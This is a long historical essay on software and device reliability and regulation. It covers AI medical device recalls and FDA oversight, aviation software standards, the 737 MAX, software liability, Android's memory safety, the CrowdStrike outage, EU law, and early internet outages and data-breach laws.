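Recalls are the closest thing to a record of failures for these devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. Those 60 accounted for 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it covered, and most were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of that gap may exist because the devices are new, since one cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a late recall. But the paper also estimates the share of devices that go without a recall for one, three and five years, using a method that allows for short follow-up.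 By those estimates, 3.4 per cent of devices had a first recall in their first year, about 1.6 per cent a year in the next two, and about 0.9 per cent a year in the two after that. This decline fits Duane's curve, but part of the learning takes place while the devices are being used on patients.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, but this link is uncertain. Among 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43. Devices without information on clinical studies had a recall rate about 39 per cent higher than those with published studies, but the range of uncertainty included no difference. Recalls also depend on how closely devices are scrutinised. Public companies made about half of the devices and accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, which could reflect hasty launches, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or wider use and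 closer scrutiny.

When Congress passed the 1976 law, it did not foresee software that a company might want to retrain every few months. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes an alternative, the "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA proposed in 2019 and Congress authorised in 2022. For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It would tell the FDA in advance what it will change, how it will test the new version and what performance that version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. After the Tyler accidents, the FDA had to press AECL to repeat its tests each time it modified the software, whereas under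 these plans the company and the FDA agree on the tests before the first change.

Other software falls outside the device law. In 2016 Congress excluded programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance read the exclusion narrowly, but the agency relaxed it in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now generally leave alone software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made the change without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner spoke of cutting "unnecessary regulation". The exclusion depends on the doctor being able to catch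 a mistake. Therac-25 operators were also supposed to be a safeguard, but their screens gave them no way to tell that anything was wrong.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. That August it published a discussion paper, and FDA officials described a possible "competency assessment" modelled loosely on how doctors train, with tests on benchmarks, then confirmation in clinical use, then monitoring after sale. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The FDA is asking how to regulate these devices before allowing any onto the market, which it could not have done for pacemakers in 1970.

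Confirmation in clinical use can rule out only fairly common errors, though. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne creams and a physician checks every prescription for the first 500 patients. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show that such errors affect fewer than about 3 per cent of patients, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. That may be enough for acne creams, because a wrong choice seldom does much harm, but it would be weak evidence of safety for a medicine that can kill.

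### The five dates

| | Medical devices in general | Devices controlled by software |
|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | By the 1960s, when devices caused an estimated 731 deaths in ten years | 1985, the Therac-25 at Marietta |
| First systematic reliability method | 1970, the Cooper Committee's count of injuries | 1983, AECL's fault tree, which left out programming errors |
| First shared standard | By 1977, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical medical equipment | Still in draft among medical physicists in 1993 |
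| First binding rule | 1938 against fraud and false labels; 1976 for review before sale | 1976, as for other devices; 1997 for software design |
| First measured effect | No reliable figure, since few failures in hospitals reached the FDA | None for injuries; studies from 2025 count recalls |

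## Software engineering and the long absence of software law

In October 1968, seventeen years before the first Therac-25 overdose, NATO's Science Committee brought more than 50 computing specialists from 11 countries to Garmisch, West Germany. They warned that programs were outgrowing the methods for writing them. The organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that programmers needed the kind of theory and discipline that other engineers had. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records the discussions, mostly in the speakers' own words.

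### The gap that engineers described in 1968

Two speakers, David and Fraser, saw "a widening gap between ambitions and achievements" at a time when failures were becoming more serious. Fraser came close to describing reliability lag outright, saying that the profession was making great progress but the demands on it were growing a good deal faster.

A favourite example was OS/360, an IBM operating system that had taken at least 5,000 person-years. Kinslow had never seen an engineer build a record-breaking bridge from untried materials for an unfamiliar kind of traffic, but he thought IBM had done the equivalent with it. Buxton blamed the habit of writing a new system each time instead of improving last year's. Duane's curve implies that starting over loses much of what engineers learned from the old design.

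Not everyone was alarmed. Buxton himself said that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and Hastings, who worked with 14 large OS/360 installations, found their users reasonably satisfied. The worry was about very large systems and those whose failure could kill people. Graham said he understood that uncritical trust in computed results had contributed to a faulty aircraft design and several serious crashes. Randell asked whether any existing system was good enough for lives to depend on it from second to second.

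The speakers relied mostly on experience rather than failure rates, and they had a stake in the outcome. Hellige (2006) argues that the report combined a greatly exaggerated account of a crisis with recipes for solving it.

### Fewer deaths than expected

Testers can try only a tiny share of a program's possible inputs, so researchers such as Edsger Dijkstra proposed proving mathematically, from a program's text, that it met its specification. Governments took up the idea as buyers. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) describes how the US Defense Department required a proof in 1983 for its most secure class of computer systems, and how Britain's Ministry of Defence did the same in 1991 for its most safety-critical programs. In Britain, a company also sued over whether the reasoning behind a microprocessor called VIPER amounted to a "proof", but it went bankrupt before a court could decide.

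Almost no commercial software ever received such a proof, yet the predicted disasters did not happen, and by 1996 programs of tens of millions of lines were running telephone exchanges. Hoare (1996) set out to explain this in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* His admission carries some weight because he had devised the logic on which many program proofs rest.

Hoare gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering habits. Managers made programmers defend each stage of a design to their colleagues, a practice that Michael Fagan of IBM had turned into a formal method in 1976. Whenever anyone changed a program, testers reran every test that had ever found a bug in it. Programmers also added checks that should have been unnecessary. In one case, programs that searched a system's records for implausible entries and reset them raised the average time between crashes from hours to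 months.

Simply fixing bugs worked better than theorists had expected. Hoare suspected that this was because some faults cause errors quickly while others hardly ever do. Suppose that customers report 100 new errors a year, and that each error would occur only once in 5,000 years. The program must then contain about 500,000 such errors, and correcting 100 a year would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth. The program is still reliable, because customers use it in such predictable ways that they rarely trigger these faults. It stops being reliable when somebody, such as an attacker, searches for them on purpose.

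Hoare took his evidence on safety from a count by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. "Computer-related accidental death" (1994) estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide, give or take 1,000, had died in such accidents by the end of 1992. About 92 per cent of the deaths came from interactions between people and computers, including confusing displays and poor procedures. Physical faults such as electrical interference caused about 4 per cent, and software errors about 3 per cent, or 30 deaths. Hoare misreported the count as several thousand deaths with about ten from software, which made software look safer than MacKenzie had found.

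One event accounts for 28 of those 30 deaths. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that then hit an American barracks. A small rounding error in the battery's timekeeping had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Restarting the system would have cleared the error. The US Army already knew of the problem, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

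*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) describes a similar failure in September 2004, when a countdown timer reached zero and shut down California air traffic controllers' voice link to aircraft across a wide area. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff had not done so. The backup failed within a minute, and aircraft came too close to one another at least five times.

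MacKenzie thought that beliefs about computer safety could be self-defeating, because people who think a computer is dangerous add safeguards, while people who trust it leave them out, as the Therac-25's makers did. If so, the gloomy forecasts may have helped prevent the disasters they predicted, and a low death toll in a cautious period is weak evidence of how many people would die in a more trusting one.

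The count also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many hours of computer use lay behind the 1,100 deaths. *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) has the same problem. It draws on 386,381 articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch". Most described only annoyance or a few hours' delay, but about once a month the news reported a death, an injury or a threat to somebody's food or shelter. Such reports were becoming more common, but computers were spreading over the same years, so the failure rate could have been falling.

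The National Research Council was more pessimistic in 2007, writing that improvements in dependability were not keeping up with the growth in complexity. Part of its evidence was that fewer than 30 per cent of commercial projects finished on time, within budget and with the required functions. That figure reflects late and cancelled projects rather than failures in use. Randell's *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* (2018) more usefully distinguishes packaged software, which has done very well, from large systems built for one customer, some of which still have the troubles of 1968. A package has thousands or millions of users who run into its faults, so its makers learn faster.

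### A standard that came early: aircraft software

Aircraft software had a shared standard before airliners depended on digital flight controls. RTCA, a US body in which manufacturers, airlines and officials write technical standards, published DO-178 in 1982, and the FAA accepted it the same year. The Airbus A320, the first airliner in which digital computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces (digital fly-by-wire), entered service in 1988.

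The standard ties the amount of evidence to the harm that a failure could do. The 1982 edition had three categories, and the 1992 edition replaced them with five levels. The current edition, DO-178C of 2011, sets these requirements:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
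| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, with a much smaller safety margin | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are carrying weight and spinning. At Level C, one test with both conditions true would run the statement that allows reverse thrust. Level B also requires a test in which the program blocks it. Level A requires two such tests, one with only the weight missing and one with only the spin missing, to show that each condition affects the result. For a decision with ten conditions, Level A requires at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

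Besides testing the software, developers must write plans and requirements, link each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, and record every change. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check much of the work. All this is expensive, and Hoare cites a report that comprehensive testing roughly quadrupled the cost of space software. The standard requires evidence of careful work rather than a specific failure rate because, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing.

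Manufacturers may propose another method, but nearly all follow DO-178, because an airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate. Governments had set up certification decades earlier, in response to accidents with much simpler aircraft, so RTCA only had to fit software into the existing system.

Flight software has had a good record since then. Investigators have not traced a fatal airliner crash to flight software that failed to meet its requirements, though there have been close calls. In August 2005, the instruments on a Boeing 777 leaving Perth indicated that it was flying both too fast and close to a stall, and the plane then climbed 2,000 feet unprompted. An instrument unit had recorded the failure of one of its sensors, but a software flaw kept it from checking that record after a restart.

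The deaths have had other causes. In January 1992 an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most likely explanation was that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but, because the autopilot was in a different mode, set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which the software followed.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes another accident in which, as with the Mars Polar Lander, every part worked as specified. In a planned test, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna blocked the dummy missile's path, so the software substituted a live one in a better position, as its designers had intended. Leveson thinks software can be reliable, and points to the Space Shuttle's control programs, which had extremely few errors in flight. She credits careful requirements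 analysis, the stage at which the Boeing 737 MAX software went wrong.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

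MCAS met its requirements. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far each activation could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. DO-178 requires less evidence for software with a lower rating, but a higher rating might not have prevented the crashes, because Level A tests would have confirmed that the code matched a dangerous requirement.

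Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once each time they report a high angle of attack, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose such systems and tightens the FAA's control over delegated reviews. Aviation already had a standard before the MAX crashes, and these corrections followed them.

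### Buyers of ordinary software carried the risk

At Garmisch, Galler asked why customers should pay for software that did not work when they did not pay for hardware that did not work. Buxton replied, in effect, that they should refuse to. Galler doubted that a typical user could reject a major system from a large manufacturer.

Software companies limited their liability through licences, which typically supplied the program "as is" and capped damages at the price paid. In 1993 the construction firm Mortenson used bidding software with a bug that the software's maker, Timberline, already knew about, and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld the licence, which limited Mortenson's damages to the fee it had paid. American courts also generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses under product liability law. Shavell's alternative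 to regulation, making firms pay for harm afterwards, was therefore mostly missing too.

Engineers had voluntary standards, beginning with one for quality assurance plans that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers issued for trial use in 1979. The business magazine CFO published a call for "a lemon law for software", modelled on the laws that protect buyers of defective cars. Legislators showed little interest. Virginia and Maryland had already adopted a model law in 2000 that made software licences easier to enforce. In 2002 a study for the US government estimated that software errors cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year.

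The British Post Office scandal shows that even serious harm from software may not lead a country to regulate it. From 1999 an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Prosecutors took more than 900 branch managers and staff to court. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Parliament had made wrongful convictions easier in 1999 by repealing a rule that required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. A 2024 law quashed the convictions but set no requirements for software.

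Some engineers wanted rules. In the 2018 discussion *A Fire Code for Software?*, Tockey responded to an article by the engineer Jack Ganssle by pointing to Leveson's comparison of software with steam boilers. Ganssle disliked the idea of a software code but noted that American cities burned almost yearly before fire codes. A firefighter had told him that bad software was more dangerous than fire because people fear fire but trust software.

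There were also reasons to wait. Most failures in the news stories that Ko, Dosono and Duriseti studied had minor consequences, and the National Research Council warned that prescribing policy with so little data was risky. A general law in 1975 might have locked in bad methods. The case for waiting is weaker for problems that programmers already knew how to fix, and one such problem has been measured closely.

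### The fall in Android's memory-safety flaws

In the languages C and C++, a program can write 300 characters into a space reserved for 256. The extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can take control of the machine. Engineers call this and related errors memory-safety flaws. By 2007 most reported security flaws were coding errors like these, and the National Research Council traced them to earlier decisions to use languages that allow them.

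This protection existed by the 1960s, when Hoare worked on a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) that checked every such access. Customers refused an offer to switch the checks off to save time. In a 1980 lecture, Hoare complained that language designers still had not learned this lesson, and said that in any respectable branch of engineering, neglecting such precautions "would have long been against the law".

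Google publishes figures for Android, its phone operating system:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws found | Share of all Android security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76 per cent |
| 2022 | 85 | 35 per cent |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from nine months) | 24 per cent |
| 2025 | not given here | under 20 per cent |

Google's engineers cut the number of memory-safety flaws by about 84 per cent in five years, or roughly 30 per cent a year, without rewriting most of the old code. They wrote new code in languages that prevent these errors, chiefly Rust, whose compiler rejects most unsafe operations before the program can run. Old code was less of a problem than they had feared, because people gradually find its flaws. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. In November 2025 Google said that it had found one potential memory-safety flaw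 in about five million lines of Rust and had caught it before release. Its historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines.

The Rust figure may rise as researchers spend more time on newer code, and the table counts flaws that people found, not attacks or losses. Android is still a clear case of reliability catching up while a system grew, and no law required it. Google pays for finding and repairing Android's flaws, which fits Hoare's remark that error rates fall dramatically once the cost returns from the customer to whoever made the error. But the remedy was known for about half a century before it was widely used in the systems that needed it.

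### CrowdStrike and two European laws

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that made its program read a 21st value from a list of 20. The program ran in the most privileged part of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. One insurer estimated the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

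CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once instead of trying it on a few machines first. Hoare's compiler would have caught this kind of error. CrowdStrike's contracts limited its liability to roughly what customers had paid. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at $500 million, sued anyway, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed. Congress held a hearing but passed no law on software reliability.

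Three months after the outage, the European Union adopted two laws that cover software, but the outage did not prompt them. The European Commission had proposed both in September 2022, and the European Parliament had approved both by March 2024.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. In proposing it, the Commission cited attacks including the WannaCry worm, which hit about 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017, and a 2021 attack through the software supplier Kaseya that closed hundreds of Swedish supermarkets. The Act therefore followed several years of harmful attacks rather than a single disaster. Earlier laws were narrower, such as the rules on passwords for connected devices that took effect in California in 2020 and Britain in 2024.

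Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident, within 24 hours of learning of it. From 11 December 2027 it will also require them to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act deals with security, so it does not set a general standard for how often software may fail.

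The revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products sold after that date. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless, and a licence cannot exclude the claim. Courts may presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence. The Commission based its proposal on a review of how the old law fitted digital products, rather than on a particular disaster.

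The directive would not have helped most of CrowdStrike's customers, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not a company's lost business. An airline in Delta's position would still depend on its contract to recover those losses.

### The five dates

| | Airliner flight-control software | General commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | By 1992, the A320 crash near Strasbourg | Before 1968, if Graham was right about the air crashes; from 1999, the Horizon prosecutions |
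| First systematic reliability method | 1970s, the requirements analysis behind the Space Shuttle's software | 1976, IBM's formal code inspections |
| First shared standard | 1982, DO-178 | 1979, the trial standard for quality assurance plans |
| First binding rule | 1982 in practice, through aircraft certificates | 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act, with its first duties on manufacturers in September 2026 |
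| First measured effect | None that separates the standard from other improvements | None yet for the law; 2019–25 for Android's change of languages |

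## Early internet services, from the 1988 worm to 2005

Internet services developed under even fewer rules than ordinary commercial software. In late 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, up from about 200 in 1982, and most of its users were researchers. No agency was responsible for the whole network, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Each university or laboratory decided how secure to make its own machines.

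### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. It got in through flaws in two common programs and by guessing passwords. One of the flaws was a memory-safety error of the kind that Hoare's compiler caught in the 1960s. The worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they had little capacity left for anything else. It destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it do so.

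Nobody counted the machines infected by the 1988 worm. The usual figure of 6,000 apparently came from somebody applying an estimated infection rate of 10 per cent at MIT to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

University programmers posted repairs within about a day, and most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the worm's release. But users had not known whom to tell, and some sites that disconnected to protect themselves could not get news of the repairs. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two flaws.

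The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the network that grew into the internet, reacted quickly. Two of its officials proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA agreed on 14 November, 12 days after the worm, to set up a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and announced it on 6 December. The Computer Emergency Response Team, which became known as the CERT Coordination Center, was to connect experts with affected users and collect reports of security flaws (DARPA, 1988). Unlike the steamboat inspectors of 1852, its staff could not order repairs or shut down unsafe machines.

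After earlier break-ins by hackers, Congress had passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, two years before the worm, and 48 states had computer-crime laws. GAO doubted that prosecutors could use the federal act against a worm, because nobody had tried and the act left key terms undefined. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the act, and the judge imposed probation, community service and a fine. The act covered only people who broke into computers, and put no duty on the organisations that ran the computers or the companies that sold the software.

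### How often the internet failed

Researchers began measuring the internet's reliability soon afterwards. *A Study of the Reliability of Internet Sites* (1990) describes a survey that polled more than 100,000 computers, and polled them again several months later, to find out how long each had been running. By the mid-1990s companies were selling goods and services over the network, and researchers were asking how often an ordinary user would fail to reach a site.

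Data cross the internet through a chain of routers, machines that pass each packet to the next point. For *End-to-End Routing Behavior in the Internet*, Paxson recruited 37 sites, mostly in North America and Europe, and had them trace the routes to one another about 40,000 times. The chance that a trace would encounter a serious problem, such as an outage of 30 seconds or more or a loop that sent packets in a circle, rose from 1.5 per cent in late 1994 to 3.3 per cent in late 1995. None of the problems became rarer, and the availability of the network's infrastructure fell from about 99.8 to 99.5 per cent.

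That is a rising failure rate, the strongest form of reliability lag, which the steamboat figures do not show over the long run. The number of computers on the internet roughly doubled every year between early 1989 and July 1995, growing about 110-fold in total. If use also doubled in 1995, the number of failed connections more than quadrupled.

However, two measurements a year apart cannot establish a trend. The US government closed its backbone, the main long-distance network, in 1995, and commercial networks took over. That may have made the year unusual, though only about a third of the routes had used the old backbone. The true failure rates were probably higher in both years, because Paxson's control program had to contact a site before the site could run a test and therefore missed some of the worst outages.

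Labovitz, Ahuja and Jahanian, in *Experimental Study of Internet Stability and Wide-Area Backbone Failures*, compared the internet with the telephone network, which was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. For nine months they recorded the routing tables of three internet providers, which list the destinations each provider can reach. When a destination disappears from a provider's table, that provider's customers can no longer reach it. Only 25 to 35 per cent of routes were available more than 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows 53 minutes of failure a year. One route in ten was available less than 95 per cent of the time, or at least 18 days of failure a year. Some of these apparent failures may have been customers changing providers, which looks the same in the tables.

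Labovitz and colleagues also had a year of fault records from a regional provider. Maintenance, power cuts and faults in cables or telephone circuits each caused about 15 or 16 per cent of its outages, while software bugs caused 1.3 per cent. They blamed some of the larger failures on how quickly the industry developed and adopted new equipment, and concluded that it had sacrificed reliability to get products to market sooner. New telephone switches took years or even decades to develop, whereas some internet routers went from design to sale in six months or less, and providers often had to buy the newest equipment to keep up with demand.

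Kalyanakrishnan, Iyer and Patel (1997), in *Reliability of Internet Hosts*, tried to fetch a page from each of 97 popular websites at regular intervals for 40 days. About 94 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The sites' computers were available 99.3 per cent of the time, so most failures came from the network between the user and the site. Most failures lasted less than 15 minutes.

Several years later, Padmanabhan, Ramabhadran and colleagues (2006) had 134 computers visit 80 websites repeatedly for a month. The median failure rate was about 1.5 per cent, compared with an average of 6 per cent in 1997. The studies used different sites and connections, and a median is less affected by the worst cases than an average, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, the failure rate seems to have fallen while internet use grew enormously.

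### Outages at America Online, eBay and the brokers

In August 1996, America Online (AOL) was the largest seller of internet access to American households, with six million subscribers, up from under one million two years earlier. On 7 August its engineers took the system down to install new switches. The job should have taken about two hours, but the service stayed down for 19. AOL gave each customer a free day. Its chief executive, Steve Case, told CNNfn that he could not promise such an outage would never happen again (*Case*, 1996).

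The Los Angeles Times article *AOL Outage May Prompt Creation of Backup Systems* quoted an executive who said that the telephone system had spoiled people, who forgot that it had taken decades to become so reliable. Telephone companies had learned from their own failures. After a software upgrade disrupted its long-distance network in 1990, AT&T began to plan each upgrade in detail and keep the old program ready to reinstall.

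Four months after the outage, AOL replaced hourly charges with a flat fee of $19.95 a month. Customers' time online rose from 45 million hours in September 1996 to 102 million in December, and thousands complained that they got only busy signals. In January 1997 AOL agreed with 36 states to pay refunds and to stop advertising throughout February. "AOL's marketing clearly got out ahead of its technological capacity," said Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 1997). The states had no rule on how often an online service must work. They objected that AOL had advertised "unlimited" access it could not deliver, and AOL denied breaking any law.

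The auction site eBay went down late on 10 June 1999 for more than 21 hours. The company refunded fees and extended auctions, which cost it $3.9 million in revenue. It then promised to do the same after any outage of two hours or more, and began building a backup system to limit outages to less than an hour. When the site failed again in August, the backup apparently did not work, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

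An outage could cost more at an online stockbroker, because prices moved while customers were locked out. For more than an hour on 3 February 1999, customers of E*Trade could not trade. CNNfn's *System glitch hits E*Trade* (1999) attributed the failure to a software change made the night before. The site failed again on each of the next two days. New York's attorney general began an inquiry. On 8 March the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, invited comments on a proposed rule that would require them to have enough capacity to handle their customers' orders.

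GAO then questioned 12 brokers, ten of which handled about 90 per cent of online trading. Eleven reported 88 outages between January and September 1999, or nearly one a month each. GAO's *On-Line Trading* (2000) warns that the true number was probably higher. One firm counted only outages that lasted at least 25 minutes and affected a quarter of its customers, and another said it had too many to track. The brokers blamed suppliers' systems most often. Most said that they had spare capacity but that installing upgrades caused failures. One had made more than 600 changes to its systems in six months. The number of online accounts had grown from 4.1 million to 10.5 million in less than two years.

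GAO recommended that the SEC require brokers to record their outages and warn customers about them. The SEC never adopted its capacity rule. By 2010 its staff had inspected at least 20 brokers, and GAO recorded their view that a rule did not seem warranted because firms were already monitoring outages and adding capacity. But in March 2020 the app-based broker Robinhood was down for most of a day while share prices were swinging sharply. In 2021 the industry's own regulator penalised Robinhood about $70 million for this and other failings, using general rules on how brokers must supervise their business.

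### Redundancy, staged releases and error budgets

Internet companies lost sales and customers when their services failed, so they had a commercial reason to prevent outages. One method was redundancy, though here too the backups had to fail independently. One broker in GAO's study kept customer records on a device with five backups. Staff disabled all five while repairing the first device, and customers lost access to 70 per cent of the trading system.

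Another method was the staged release, in which engineers give a new version to a small share of users, compare its errors with those of the old version, and extend it only if the results are good. Suppose a site receives 100 million requests in 30 days and a faulty version fails every request for an hour. About 139,000 requests fail if every user has that version, compared with about 1,400 if 1 per cent of users have it. Google's engineers later estimated that about 70 per cent of their outages came from changes to a working system.

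Google made this kind of work a profession. In 2003 it asked Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, to run a small operations team, and he staffed it with programmers who automated much of the routine work. Google named the role site reliability engineering. At most companies, developers wanted to release new features quickly, while operations staff wanted to change as little as possible. Google addressed this conflict with the error budget, which sets a shared limit on how unreliable a service may be.

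The managers of a service first choose a target, such as 99.9 per cent availability. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may fail for 43 minutes:

| Availability target | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9 per cent | 43 minutes |
| 99.99 per cent | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999 per cent | 26 seconds |

Engineers can release new features as often as they like while some of the budget remains. If a bad release uses 30 minutes, they have 13 left. Once they have used up the budget, they stop all releases except urgent repairs and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. With a 99.9 per cent target, eBay's failure in June 1999 would have used up 30 months of budget in a day.

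The target is deliberately below 100 per cent, because a user whose own connection fails 1 per cent of the time can hardly notice whether the website is available 99.99 or 99.999 per cent of the time, and the last fraction is expensive. If engineers never use the downtime the target allows, they could probably release features faster.

Error budgets suit websites because failures there are frequent enough to count and usually do little harm. By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without an error support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability, and a busy site receives that many in seconds. But an error budget gives every failed request the same weight, and it does not count harms that leave the service running, such as the theft of customer records.

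### Rules on stolen data but not on outages

In 1992, after the AT&T failure and several others, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began requiring telephone companies to report outages. By the late 1990s the requirement covered any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and affected at least 30,000 customers. Researchers used these reports to calculate how reliable the telephone network was. Internet providers did not have to report their outages. The FCC tried a voluntary scheme in 2000, but a message to a network operators' mailing list, *GAO report on outages at online trading sites* (2000), said that its writer had not heard of any provider taking part.

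Lawmakers acted sooner on stolen data. In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California payroll database holding the records of about 265,000 state employees, who did not find out until late May. That September the governor signed a law requiring businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when somebody had probably obtained their unencrypted personal details, such as social security or bank card numbers. It took effect in July 2003. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals posing as customers had obtained personal records. At first it notified only people in California, where the law required it, but after protests it notified about 145,000 people across the country. Other states copied the law, the last being Alabama in 2018.

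Breach-notification laws give companies a reason to protect data by making failures public, but do not tell them how to protect it. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent. The effect was probably small because criminals obtain personal details in many other ways, and because a notification letter can only warn people after their data has been stolen.

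Card companies wrote a more detailed standard. Thieves had been stealing card numbers from online shops since the 1990s, and around the end of 1999 an intruder took about 300,000 from the music seller CD Universe. Visa introduced its own security rules in 2001, and in December 2004 the main card companies merged their requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Among other things, it requires shops to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks and forbids them to keep the security code printed on the card. Businesses that accept cards agree to the standard by contract, not because governments impose it, and can face fines or lose the right to take cards if they violate it.

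A standard does not guarantee security. In June 2005 MasterCard announced that an intruder at the payment processor CardSystems had exposed up to 40 million card accounts. The year before, an assessor had passed CardSystems under Visa's earlier rules, but the company was keeping data that those rules required it to delete.

The difference in how the law treats outages and breaches partly reflects who knows about a failure and who is harmed by it. Customers notice at once when a website is down, and the company loses their business. The victims of a breach may never learn which company lost their details, so unless a law requires disclosure, the company can keep quiet and leave them to deal with the harm. On this view, legislators were right to start with breaches. The argument for leaving outages unregulated is weaker when customers cannot easily switch, as with a bank, or when many companies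 depend on the same supplier.

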